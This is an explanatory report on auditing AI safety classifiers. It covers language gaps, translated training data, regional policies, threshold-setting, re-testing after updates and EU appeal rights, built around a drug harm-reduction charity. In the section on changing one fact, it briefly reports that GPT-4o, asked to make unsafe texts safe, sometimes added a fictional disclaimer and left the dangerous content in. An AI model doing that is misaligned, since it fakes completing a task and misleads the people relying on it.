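Bad translation may account for some of this. On an automatic quality measure, the translated rules averaged 43% in Igbo and 54% in Yoruba, while the conversations scored above 90% in both. The team discarded every pair in which either part scored 70% or less, but it had calibrated that cut-off with just one native speaker in each of four languages.

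PolyGuard is the only model that didn't do worse outside English. This is less impressive than it looks because about half the conversations break the rules that apply to them, so a program that flagged every conversation would score about 67.

The error rates behind the averages also varied widely between languages. When everything was translated, the error rate was 24% in Swahili and 44% in Nyanja, a language of Malawi.

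The gap is much smaller for newer chatbots' own refusals. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares models' safety scores in English with their scores across four languages including English. Among the 12 models that had room to improve, the average drop was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores on both measures. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) relied on human annotators and also found safeguards only slightly weaker outside English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train on.

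These results make it unsafe to assume that English is always the best-protected language. But they come from chatbots, many of which are far larger than the classifiers that deployers run on every message. The charity therefore couldn't rely on these results when choosing a filter for Indonesian.

Training in more languages helps classifiers. *CultureGuard* (2025) compares an English-trained NVIDIA guard model with a multilingual one built on the same base. On the test set that accompanies the multilingual model, the English-trained model had an average F1 across languages of 63.9 on users' prompts and 79.0 on chatbots' responses. The multilingual model scored 85.2 and 85.5.

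Human moderation can also be uneven across languages. Singh and colleagues found that 97% of the Bluesky posts labelled "rude" were in English, compared with 49% of those labelled for self-harm. Bluesky appears to rely on human reviewers to recognise rudeness, and they may mostly catch it in a language they read. It could also be that most of the posts users report are in English.

### What translation carries over

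Many multilingual classifiers learn from translated English data because little else exists. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team wrote one safety policy and machine-translated its training data into 15 more languages. Chinese and English still make up almost half of the examples, and the model supports 119 languages and dialects. Mozilla.ai's *PolyGuard* page lists 17 languages for PolyGuard, all with the same MLCommons hazard categories.

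To produce a translated example, software translates the English message and copies its label. Checks can show that the translation means the same as the original, but not that a speaker of the new language would have chosen the same label. If the English data mark safer-use advice as unsafe, the Indonesian data will too, however accurate the translation.

Some labels become wrong when a dataset is translated. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 people who build language tools or harmful-content detectors, most of them specialists in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic or Quechua. A Swahili specialist said that Americans call a friend "dawg", whereas calling someone a dog is disrespectful in Kenya, and that "fat" is an insult in America but suggests beauty and wealth in Africa. The specialist complained that Perspective scored such words on an "American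 scale". Labels in a translated dataset would have the same problem, since they record how the words sound to the original annotators.

Translating English data also can't add abuse that the data never contained. During the violence around Kenya's 2007 election, people used "madoadoa", Swahili for "spots", to stir up hatred. By the 2022 election, they had switched to a phrase from a popular song. In India, "shuttlecock" is a slur for Muslim women who wear a burka. An English-speaking annotator would pass these terms as harmless, and a translator would have no reason to produce them as examples of hate.

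The translation may be poor. Kenyan researchers told Shahid and colleagues that Google Translate favours outdated forms of Sheng, a mixture of Swahili and English, and Quechua specialists objected to datasets built from old Bible translations. The interviews can't show how often such problems cause wrong decisions. Some complaints concern older techniques, such as reducing words to their roots, which current classifiers based on language models don't need.

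Tests translated from English miss the same local harms as the training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that its smallest model scores 86.1 on both its own multilingual test and PolyGuardPrompts, and calls the match reassuring. But both tests started as English safety data, so neither could show whether the model misses a local slur. *UbuntuGuard* starts from a better source, questions written by African experts, but its rules still came from GPT-5.

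Local speakers could remedy this by writing new examples and relabelling the translated ones, but somebody would have to pay them. A Quechua researcher told Shahid and colleagues that volunteers take months to annotate data, and several interviewees said that large companies wanted their datasets or labour for free.

### A global floor, regional rules or community rules

One way to serve everybody is to enforce a short list of prohibitions worldwide and leave the rest open. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) argues that any universal boundary of harm is flawed, since a picture of a needle can hurt someone with a phobia, and a picture of a baby can hurt someone who recently had a miscarriage. This is a good argument against a single complete policy, but a short list only has to include what nobody should permit.

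The harder problem is keeping the worldwide minimum small. MLCommons includes drug crimes in the minimum it recommends for every region, yet Jiang and colleagues found more disagreement about selling marijuana than about any other harm. Even for the sexualisation of minors, countries' rankings differed by 45 places, tied for the largest gap in the survey. No country's ranking means that its people want to permit it, but people may understand the phrase differently, and a worldwide rule would need very exact wording.

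Regional policies could reflect local law and opinion more closely. Abdullahi and colleagues want regions to have some sovereignty over what counts as acceptable, which leaves open who should speak for each region. A government can use local rules to silence its critics, and the unexplained labels on Turkish accounts show how hard that would be to detect from outside. Publishing the legal demand behind each label would help, as would hiding content only in the country that made the demand.

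A majority can also use local rules against a minority without help from the state. A Tamil researcher told Shahid and colleagues that the annotators companies hire are usually men, who would rate "you are my sweetheart" as harmless. Women who had experienced harassment, the researcher said, recognised it as part of a pattern. A policy based on average opinion in India could reflect local norms and still miss abuse of Indian women. Regional rules therefore need input from the people the abuse targets, even if they are few.

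Community policies avoid some of this by letting much smaller groups decide. The charity's own rules are an example, and Bluesky lets anyone run a labelling service. But a community's labels reach only the users who subscribe to them, and the people a community harms may not be members of it. The members of a forum that exists to harass a journalist would write a policy that allows harassment. Enforcement would also depend on how well the classifier handles the community's language, so a Nyanja-speaking community could write excellent rules that the classifier often misapplies.

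These options work better together. A narrow set of minimum rules would stop the harassing forum from exempting itself, country rules would cover specific legal demands, and communities would decide everything else. In Indonesia, the charity could keep its own policy and hide only what the law required. But if the law there treated safer-use advice as promoting drugs, no set of policies would let the charity obey it and still do its job, and the charity would have to decide whether to operate in the country.

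## How a deployer can find out which policy a classifier enforces

The charity can learn most of what it needs by sending messages to a classifier and recording the verdicts, without the weights, the training data or the provider's help. People who know the charity's rules will need to spend a few days deciding what the verdicts should have been.

### Writing the rules as cases

The charity's rewritten drug rule lists four kinds of message to flag, four kinds to allow and two borderline kinds. The volunteers collect or invent 20 messages of each kind and label each one with the correct verdict, which gives them 200 cases.

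People who write test cases tend to start with plain violations. Lu and colleagues divide platform policies into regulated content, context, exceptions and effects on enforcement, and these categories can serve as a checklist of what else to cover. The test set should also have chatbot replies, including one that declines to help somebody buy pills, because OpenAI warns that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content.

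A few cases should test for undocumented limits. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text and that its published documentation omitted this. The charity could put a dealer's notice at the end of a long, harmless post and see whether the classifier still catches it.

Two volunteers then label all 200 cases independently, without seeing the classifier's verdicts or each other's. Suppose both say "flag" for 70 cases and "allow" for 100, and they split on the other 30, with each of them flagging 15 that the other allowed. They agree on 85% of the cases, but two people who flagged that often at random would agree on 51%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

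κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.69

Pinterest uses kappa in the same way, according to *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026). A low value there triggers a review, because it means that the policy is ambiguous or the training hasn't worked. The charity would learn more from reading the 30 disputed cases than from kappa. If 12 of them are invitations to split an order, the volunteers should rewrite the rule on splitting orders before they blame any classifier for misapplying it.

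Pinterest's figures for adult content suggest that a small charity should be wary of using a language model as the second labeller. Compared with a single non-expert person, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a "balanced" prompt caught 22.5 percentage points more of the violations, but its false-alarm rate was 47.7 points higher. GPT-5 caught 13.5 points more than the person, with a false-alarm rate 16.5 points higher. A majority vote of three people improved on the single person on both measures, but only by 3 or 4 points.

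### Sampling the real traffic

Invented cases can't show how often each problem occurs, so the charity also has to read real messages. False alarms are easy to find because 4,950 of the 5,850 messages the classifier flags each day break no rule. Volunteers can collect 200 false alarms by reading about 240 randomly chosen flagged messages.

Misses are much harder to find. The classifier misses 100 violations a day among 94,150 unflagged messages, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one. Sampling messages where misses are likely works better. Suppose 4,000 of the unflagged messages mention a price or a delivery. The volunteers read a random 400 of these and find 8 offers of drugs. They have read a tenth of the group, so it probably contains about 80 misses.

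They also read 600 of the other 90,150 unflagged messages and find no violations. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with a violation rate of up to about 3 in 600, or 0.5%, which would mean about 450 more misses. The classifier catches 900 violations a day, so its recall could be anywhere from about 63% to 92%, even before allowing for sampling error in the first group. The charity could narrow the range by reading messages that users reported, messages that scored just below the threshold, and messages that a second classifier flagged.

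### Sorting the false alarms

The volunteers reread the 200 false alarms, applying the provider's published definitions. They should mix in a similar number of unflagged messages so that they can't guess the classifier's verdict. They find that 130 of the false alarms fit the definitions and 50 don't. The definitions are too short to settle the other 20.

| What the message contains | Fits the provider's definition | Doesn't fit | Unclear | Total |
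|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer-use advice | 78 | 4 | 8 | 90 |
| Account of the writer's own use | 40 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Question about prices | 8 | 6 | 4 | 18 |
| Warning about a dangerous batch | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Nothing about drugs | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| All | 130 | 50 | 20 | 200 |

About 65% of the false alarms are therefore policy mismatches. The margin of error for a random sample of this size is

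1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.066

or about 7 percentage points either way. The margin doesn't cover the unclear messages. If all 20 were mismatches too, the share would be 75%.

A perfectly accurate version of the same classifier would still flag 65% of the 4,950 daily false alarms, or about 3,200 messages a day. The charity can start with safer-use advice and accounts of drug use, which make up 118 of the 130 mismatches. The row for warnings has only 12 messages, too few to support any percentage, so the charity would need to collect more of them before drawing a conclusion.

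If the classifier can quote the policy text behind its verdicts, as Majumdar and colleagues had their models do, the charity can also sort errors by the rule quoted. The quoted rule may not be the real cause of the error, but if the classifier keeps quoting the ban on encouragement when it flags safer-use advice, that ban is the first sentence to rewrite.

### Changing one fact

A classifier could wrongly flag a message about fentanyl for many reasons. The charity can isolate one reason by writing pairs of messages that differ in a single fact.

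| First message | Second message | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| "Can anyone bring me some pills tonight?" | "Can anyone bring me some naloxone tonight?" | Flag, allow |
| "Start with half and wait an hour" | "Start with four and don't wait" | Allow, flag |
| "The blue pills from the van by the station are too strong" | "The blue pills going round are too strong" | Flag, allow |
| "Anyone got a spare pill for me?" | "Anyone got a spare bean for me?" | Flag, flag |

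The verdict should change in each of the first three pairs, because the fact that differs matters under the charity's policy. It should stay the same in the last pair, where only the slang differs.

Suppose the volunteers write 40 pairs whose verdicts should differ. The classifier gets both messages right in 12 pairs, flags both in 22, allows both in 5 and gets both wrong in 1. Tossing a coin for each message would get both right in about 10 pairs, so the classifier hardly distinguishes a request for pills from a request for naloxone. The 22 pairs in which it flags both suggest that it mostly reacts to the subject. If the classifier reads a written policy, the charity should also keep the message the same and edit the rule, as the policy-flip tests do.

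A language model can draft the pairs, but a person has to check them. When Oesterling and colleagues asked GPT-4o to edit unsafe texts until they were safe, it sometimes added a note that the text was fictional and left the dangerous part in place.

### Recovering rules that nobody wrote down

So far the volunteers can only find mismatches they thought to test for. To find others, they can work backwards from a large number of verdicts to the rules that would produce them. Oesterling and colleagues do this with what they call Annotator Policy Models. They developed the method to study the people and language models that label training data, but it needs only texts and verdicts, so it should also work on a classifier. It has four steps:

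1. GPT-4o reads a safety dataset and lists every word or phrase that bears on safety. The team merges near-duplicates and related items ("bullets" and "gunpowder" become "ammunition"), which leaves 483 concepts.
2. Software compares each text with the concepts and marks the closest ones as present, about ten per text.
3. A simple model learns to predict the annotator's verdicts from those concepts alone. One version gives each concept a weight and adds them up. The other produces rules such as "unsafe if A and B are both present, or if C is".
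4. To compare two annotators, the team takes the rules found for one and removes those also found for the other.

As a check, the team compared the GPT-4o run that treated drugs as safe with one that treated weapons as safe. As expected, the leftover rules were about weapons for the first run and about drugs for the second.

The charity could run a few thousand old messages through its classifier, have volunteers label the same messages, and fit one model to the classifier's verdicts and another to the volunteers'. If a rule combining "opioid" and "dose" appears only in the first model, the classifier may be applying a rule that the volunteers don't, which the charity can test with pairs of messages.

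The fitted models are only rough copies. The paper's headline accuracy is above 80%, but across five language models, accuracy ranged from 71% to 83% on responses about drugs and weapons and from 74% to 80% on a second dataset. The version with explicit rules caught only 47% to 78% of the texts annotators had called unsafe. The classifier may therefore still enforce a rule that is missing from the fitted model.

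Exceptions are a more serious problem for the charity. In these models a concept can only count towards "unsafe", so they can't apply a rule such as "flag talk of drugs unless it is safety advice". Oesterling and colleagues chose this to avoid silly rules such as "safe if it mentions food". A deployer can partly get around this limit by adding concepts from its written policy, such as "offers a supply" and "explains how to reduce risk".

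Comparing rules can also help explain why annotators disagree. The team fitted a model to each of its 123 human raters and looked for rules that the safety experts' labels didn't support. Those rules revealed gaps in the policy and raters who had misunderstood the task, which the team calls an operational failure. Differences between groups of raters pointed to differences in values. College-educated raters flagged a reply that suggested tea for a cough, apparently because it resembled medical advice, while raters with less schooling accepted it.

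That last example rests on one conversation. More importantly, people did the sorting by reading the rules and the texts behind them. The fitted models show what annotators disagree about, but not why. A rule about opioids and doses would look the same whether the provider had meant to ban dosing advice or had trained on too few harmless examples of it.

The charity's volunteers also have unwritten rules, and old removals are a record of them. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) extracted such rules from comments that moderators had removed in 97 Reddit communities in 2016 and 2017. For each community, they split comments into two pieces and trained a small language model to score each piece separately, so that the combined scores predicted whether moderators had removed the comment. Such a model can also score a short phrase by itself, so the team could make a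 table of phrases for each community and compare the tables.

In r/fantasyfootball, phrases such as "should I use" strongly predicted removal, probably because the rules forbid separate threads about a member's own team. In r/Games, the names of games and companies were also strong predictors, and the researchers found that moderators had often removed criticism of game companies, though no written rule clearly called for that. Giving ChatGPT a community's official rules didn't improve its predictions on average (an F1 of 0.68, against 0.70 with only the community's name), which also suggests that the written rules left a lot out.

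Short phrases lose much of the context. The model had an F1 of 0.69 with three-word windows, compared with 0.81 for a similar model that read whole comments. Neither model was given the thread a comment belonged to. Some cues were also misleading. When the team wrote 50 harmless comments containing the word "mod", 16 of 60 community models marked all 50 for removal.

Kim and colleagues found that in 16% of communities, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments that mentioned "mod", which they take as a sign of low tolerance for any talk of moderators. But removed comments made up half of their dataset, compared with about 5% of ordinary Reddit traffic. If moderators removed 90% of "mod" comments in the balanced data, they would have removed about 32% in ordinary traffic, which is still high but means that most such comments stay up.

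Each community supplied between 2,600 and 248,000 training examples, and the charity's volunteers may not have removed that many posts. But the charity can collect as many of the classifier's decisions as it can afford to query. It could also skip the training and submit short phrases directly to the classifier, although a classifier may treat a bare phrase differently from the same words in a sentence.

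If the weights are downloadable, a deployer can also look inside the model. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reduced small classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam and toxicity to 16 yes-or-no signals read from their internal activity. A simple rule over those signals reproduced 88.8% of the classifiers' decisions on average. On five of the six tasks, the 16 signals matched 91.6% of decisions, compared with 74.6% for 32 words looked up in the text. Lists of trigger words like Kim's therefore probably miss much of what a classifier uses.

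However, when a classifier's verdict differed from the correct label, the J-Miner rule matched the verdict only 66.2% of the time, and these are the cases an auditor cares about most. The signals are also named after words that may not occur in the text. In one example, the signals "worse" and "amazing" were both active for a negative review that contained neither word. None of the classifiers tested was a guard model with a long policy, so the method is promising but unproven for this purpose.

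### Choosing a remedy

Each kind of error needs its own fix, and the wrong one can waste months.

| What the audit finds | Remedy | Example from the charity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain errors score just above the threshold, and real violations score much higher | New threshold | Most of the 30 flagged messages that aren't about drugs |
| A category flags only content that the deployer allows | Switch the category off | Specialised medical advice |
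| A category flags allowed content but also catches real violations | Classifier that reads a written policy | Safer-use advice flagged in the category that also catches dealers |
| The verdict stays the same when the deciding fact changes | Another model | Pills and naloxone |
| Two labellers disagree about what the rule means | Rewrite the rule | Splitting an order |
| The message lacks a fact that the rule depends on | Human review | A photo of pills with no caption |

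The scores help to choose between the first and third rows, since no threshold can separate messages that score alike.

A set of labelled cases can also serve as the policy. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that compares each new message with stored precedents and takes a vote among the labels of those that are similar enough. Relabelling the precedents changes the policy. That would suit a charity whose volunteers find it easier to decide cases than to write rules, but the pills and naloxone messages have nearly identical wording, so the system might match each of them with the wrong precedent.

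If the remedy is another model, the charity has to compare several on its own policy. ROOST, an American non-profit that promotes open-source safety tools, published a guide to choosing and combining such models in October 2026. As Ponak and colleagues describe it, the guide covers judging a model by its accuracy on the deployer's policy, its cost at the deployer's scale, its speed, and how easily the deployer can steer it when the policy changes. It also covers when to pass a message from a small model to a larger one, how to set thresholds, and when one model is enough.

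ROOST also invited people to a workshop on 27 October called "Does a Model Follow Your Rules?", where participants would run a policy they work with on several models and see where the models disagree. The charity could do the same in an afternoon with its 200 cases and 40 pairs.

The vendor Musubi co-wrote the guide and at the same time released its PolicyLM-1.7B, which the guide shows how to use for live chat. Musubi therefore has an interest in how the guide weighs speed against close reading of a policy. The advice to test on one's own policy is harder to fault, since the results could just as easily count against Musubi's model. Musubi has also been frank about the limits of its earlier model, whose Baseten page recommends sending flagged messages to review and keeping a person or a stronger model in charge of bans and takedowns.

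### Setting the threshold from the costs

A threshold sets how many false alarms the deployer will accept to avoid a miss. Suppose a missed violation is λ times as bad as a false alarm, and a message has a probability s of breaking the charity's rules. Letting it through has an expected cost of λ × s, and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − s. The charity should therefore flag the message when

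s > 1 ÷ (1 + λ)

The charity may need different thresholds for the forum and the chatbot. On the forum, a false alarm makes a post wait for a volunteer, so the charity might decide that missing a dealer is 20 times worse than a false alarm. Then λ is 20 and the threshold is about 0.05. In the chatbot, a false alarm could block advice about naloxone. If the charity considers that four times worse than letting a bad reply through, λ is 0.25 and the threshold is 0.8.

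The formula works only if the score is a calibrated probability that content breaks the charity's policy, and it usually isn't. OpenAI calibrates its scores to its own categories. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers it tested, but that their confidence scores were less reliable. Musubi's earlier model misses too many violations at a threshold of 0.5, so it needs a threshold of 0.115 for custom policies, or 0.435 to reduce false alarms.

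It is safer to try several thresholds on labelled messages and add up the costs. *Safety-Flag* (2026) gives the formula

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

where R is the average cost per message, π is the share of messages that break the rules, FA is the share of permitted messages that the classifier flags, and Miss is the share of violations it lets through. The table applies this to the charity's 100,000 daily messages, counting each false alarm as 1. The middle threshold is the one it uses now.

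| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Cost if λ = 20 | Cost if λ = 50 | Cost if λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11,880 | 40 | 12,680 | 13,880 | **19,880** |
| Middle | 4,950 | 100 | 6,950 | **9,950** | 24,950 |
| High | 990 | 250 | **5,990** | 13,490 | 50,990 |

A different threshold minimizes the total loss at each value of λ. Even when a miss is 20 times worse than a false alarm, the high threshold gives the lowest loss, because violations are so rare that false alarms make up most of the total.

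The best model can change for the same reason. In *Safety-Flag*, Qwen2.5-32B did best in most conditions, but OLMo-2-7B did better when harmful content was rare, and Gemma-2-9B did best only when harmful content was common and misses were penalized heavily. A leaderboard that uses one mix of content can therefore rank the wrong model first for a forum where 1% of messages break the rules.

Volunteers may find it hard to say whether a missed dealer is 20 or 50 times worse than a delayed post. They can instead limit the share of passed messages that break a rule, as *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) does. If the limit is 2 in 1,000, the charity should choose the middle threshold, where the share is about 1 in 1,000, over the high threshold, where it is 2.5 in 1,000. The paper also tests a method that adds a margin for sampling error, which matters when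 the estimate of that share rests on only a few known misses.

Some models leave a deployer almost no room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from a guard model that reasons before it answers were at 0 or 1. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless content, the model kept about a tenth of its recall. General-purpose models can have the same problem. In *ConformalGuard* (2026), GPT-4o's recall was 56% at every false-alarm target from 0.1% to 1%, and 89% at a target of 5%. With models like these, the charity would have to adjust the wording of its policy instead.

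A handful of labelled messages is too few to set a threshold reliably. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested TypeSafe's decision model on 31 benchmarks. Fitting the threshold on ten labelled items raised the median F1 from 0.706 to 0.793, and using many more items raised it to 0.822. But on the benchmarks whose labels the researchers had validated, a threshold fitted on ten items did slightly worse than the default of 0.5. The charity should label a few hundred messages, choose the threshold on half of them and measure the error rates on the other half.

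### Testing again after every update

These results apply only to the version of the classifier that was tested. Perspective's provider retrained its model without version numbers or a list of changes. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues report that when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a well-known set of prompts in 2023, about 10,000 had changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 had changed the other way, reducing the number labelled toxic by 49%. A forum with a fixed threshold could have lost half of its flags without changing anything.

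A rerun should compare individual verdicts as well as the total, which can rise even when an update introduces new errors. Suppose the charity's classifier got 150 of the 200 cases right before an update and gets 152 right afterwards. The update fixed 12 cases and broke 10, and 8 of those 10 are safer-use replies that the charity wants allowed but the classifier now flags.

The charity shouldn't wait for an announcement to check for changes. Tian and colleagues describe two routine checks at Pinterest. In the first, Pinterest reruns the same model and prompt on the same expert-labelled items, so any significant change in quality points to a technical fault, a changed dependency or randomness in the system. In the second, it uses newly labelled items, and a drop in quality suggests that users' content has changed. Pinterest also has people check a random sample of each day's items, according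 to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026). The charity could run its 200 cases every week and add 20 recent messages each month.

When the charity changes its policy, it has to update the labels before it tests the model. Pinterest's experts first relabel the old items under the new rules, which shows how many verdicts the new wording reverses, and then measure whether the model has adapted. If the charity skipped the relabelling, a model that followed the new rule correctly would appear to have got worse.

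Sometimes the provider withdraws the classifier, as Jigsaw is doing with Perspective. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says users will get no direct help moving to another service. Forums with their own labelled cases can still run them on each candidate replacement, but they will have to choose a new threshold, since a score of 0.7 from one model doesn't mean the same thing as 0.7 from another.

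## How users and deployers can contest a decision or a policy

A member of the charity's forum advises people to start with half a pill from an unfamiliar batch, and the classifier removes her post. Her dispute is with the charity, which can restore the post. The charity has a separate dispute with the provider, whose built-in policy forbids advice that the charity wants to allow. Restoring her post doesn't resolve that second dispute. In the audit example, the classifier flagged about 3,200 permitted messages a day because the two policies differ. If users appealed 5% of those flags, the volunteers would have to grant about 160 appeals every day.

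She might also lose her appeal because the charity can't say which rule the classifier applied. Suppose the classifier is Llama Guard 4 and it returns "unsafe" with the code for non-violent crimes, a category that includes fraud, threats and hacking as well as drug crimes. The charity tells her that her post promoted a crime. She assumes she was flagged as a dealer and replies that she has never sold drugs. The volunteer who reads her appeal doesn't know which rule led to the flag, and her reply answers an accusation nobody made. A careful volunteer would ignore the flag and apply the charity's own rules, but a hurried one might assume there was a good reason for it.

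### What EU law gives the user

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users a right to reasons for a decision and, on larger platforms, a right to appeal. EUR-Lex (2026) lists the 2022 regulation as in force. A service's duties under the DSA depend on its type, according to the text published by the Council of the European Union. Intermediary services carry or store other people's information, hosting services store it, and online platforms store it and spread it to the public.

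| Article | What the service has to do | Which services |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Publish its restrictions and enforce them fairly | All intermediary services |
| 17 | Give the user reasons for a restriction | Hosting services, including platforms |
| 20 | Run a free complaint system | Online platforms, except micro and small enterprises |
| 21 | Cooperate with outside dispute bodies | Online platforms, except micro and small enterprises |

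Article 14 requires terms to be "clear, plain, intelligible, user-friendly and unambiguous" and to include information about the tools that enforce them. A forum that published only "no promotion of drugs" and let a vendor's taxonomy define the details would struggle to comply. It is less clear whether a forum that used a policy-reading classifier would have to publish its full prompt, since the article covers policies and tools but doesn't mention prompts.

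Article 17 is the most useful article against an unexplained flag. By the day a restriction takes effect, the service must tell the user which term the post broke and why, what facts it relied on, whether it used automated means, and how to appeal. This doesn't apply if the service has no contact details for the user or if the post is deceptive bulk advertising. A category code alone wouldn't meet this standard. If the charity's terms allow safer-use advice, it can't write an honest statement of reasons for removing a post that gives it, and a volunteer who tried would discover the mistake before anyone appealed.

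Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain. They can do so if the platform restricted their post, or if they reported someone else's post and want it removed. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, and the platform can't rely solely on automation, but this doesn't guarantee that a person will read each complaint.

Article 21 lets users take a dispute to any certified outside body, free or for a nominal fee, and they can still go to court. The body normally has 90 days to decide. If it sides with the user, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. But the body can't impose its decision on the platform.

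The charity may be exempt from Articles 20 and 21 as a small enterprise, which the EU usually defines as one with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. If so, its European members have a right to reasons but no statutory appeal, though the charity could easily offer one.

These rights also apply only to information that users provide. A chatbot's reply doesn't come from a user, so on a literal reading the charity doesn't have to explain to anyone why a filter blocked advice about naloxone. The person who needed the advice may never learn that the chatbot had written it.

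These articles also don't give anyone a claim against the company that trained the classifier. The duties fall on the service that removes the post, and an appeal is mostly about whether the removal followed that service's own terms. A deployer could therefore remove the formal conflict between its terms and the classifier by copying the provider's definitions into those terms. The forum member would then have broken the rules, and her best remaining argument would be that Article 14 requires the charity to respect her fundamental rights when it enforces its terms.

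### How often appeals succeed

Most of these disputes are about a platform's own policy. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' terms rather than the law. Since the act began to apply, users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems.

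Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the figures that very large platforms reported for the second half of 2025. Two other sources cover the outside bodies. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026 at that body, which handles disputes about six social networks. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares reports from five such bodies, including User Rights in Berlin, where Eder and Russo work.

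| Who decided | Source | Decisions | Against the platform's first decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms, since the DSA began to apply | European Commission | 165 million | 30% |
| Very large platforms, second half of 2025 | Maynard | 45.3 million | 39% |
| TikTok alone | Maynard | 15.4 million | 46% |
| YouTube alone | Maynard | 7.0 million | 10% |
| Outside bodies, second half of 2025 | Maynard | 7,770 | 85% |
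| Appeals Centre Europe, content reviewed | Appeals Centre Europe | 2,907 | 59% |
| User Rights, cases with a substantive review | Eder and colleagues | – | 72% |

Maynard's total for platforms leaves out Google Search, which reported 17.8 million complaints without saying how they ended.

The 85% in the fifth row is misleading. When a platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe can rule for the user by default. It made 7,378 of its 10,285 decisions this way, most of them about suspended accounts. It ruled against platforms in 88% of all its decisions, compared with 59% of those where it could see the content. The 85% probably includes many defaults too, and a default isn't evidence that the platform misjudged a post.

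Appeals Centre Europe overturned 65 out of 100 removals that it could review under platforms' rules on restricted goods and services, a higher rate than for any other type of rule. This is encouraging for the charity's members because those rules probably include the ones on drugs, though the figures don't separate drugs from other goods.

Outside bodies also handle complaints about under-flagging. In 39% of Appeals Centre Europe's eligible disputes, someone wanted a platform to remove content. When the Centre could review that content, it disagreed with the platform's decision to leave it up 63% of the time, and 70% of the time for reported hate speech.

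### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

TikTok reversed its decision in 46% of the complaints it ruled on in the second half of 2025, yet Global Dating Insights reports that later checks confirmed 97.6% of TikTok's automated decisions as correct. Both figures can be true because people choose which decisions to appeal.

Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, and 2,400 of the removals are mistakes. Half of the people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and so do 1.5% of the people whose posts were correctly removed. The platform receives 1,200 justified appeals and 1,464 unjustified ones. If it decides all of them correctly, it reverses 45% of the removals that were appealed, although only 2.4% of all removals were mistakes.

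A reversal rate can also greatly understate how often the classifier is wrong. If the charity's reviewers used the provider's definitions, they would reject every appeal about safer-use advice, and the classifier would appear to make no mistakes on the subject. Many users never appeal because they don't know they can or don't expect to win. On a drug forum, some would also rather not draw attention to themselves.

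Differences between platforms are hard to interpret for similar reasons. YouTube reversed its decision in only 10% of complaints, but it also imposed 1.5 million suspensions for repeatedly filing "manifestly unfounded" complaints, which Article 23 of the DSA allows. YouTube may receive an unusual number of hopeless complaints, or it may judge complaints unusually strictly. The shopping site SHEIN reversed its decision in 93.5% of complaints. Some of its sellers may have won by sending a missing document, in which case the original removal was reasonable given what SHEIN knew then.

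Article 15 of the DSA makes services report how many decisions they reversed after complaints and, as a separate measure, indicators of how accurate their automated tools are. Small enterprises are exempt from these reports too. An audit of a random sample is still the only good way for the charity to learn its error rate.

TikTok's moderators could plausibly look at every complaint, but the volume means they could not spend long on each one. According to Social Media Today, TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, up from 3,674 in the previous half-year. Dividing the 15.4 million complaints among the earlier 3,674 gives each moderator about 34 complaints per working day, on top of their other work.

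### What an appeal does for the person who makes it

A user can win a dispute and still not get the post back. In cases decided by the dispute body User Rights, TikTok's eventual handling of the content matched the body's recommendation almost 90% of the time, but Meta's did so only about 13% of the time. Complainants got what they had asked for in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and fewer than 7% on Meta's platforms. Eder and colleagues work for a dispute body and for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in platforms taking disputes seriously, though a dispute body has little reason to exaggerate how often platforms ignore it.

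Appeals Centre Europe describes a case in which Facebook removed a nude photograph by a Czech artist, who had blurred the nipples as Meta's rules require. The artist submitted a dispute in December 2025, the Centre disagreed with the removal, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. An appeal can fix this kind of mistake because the removal was an error under Meta's own policy. An artist who objected to the nipple rule itself would have had a much weaker case, because the Centre judges decisions by the platform's policies and the standards and exceptions that go with them, including those that refer to human rights.

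People also need a way to explain themselves. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta's appeals process made this too difficult. Meta denied breaking the law, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. On 30 November 2026 the Commission announced binding changes, which Meta has four months to make (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, reports that users will be able to explain themselves in a text box and attach up to three files.

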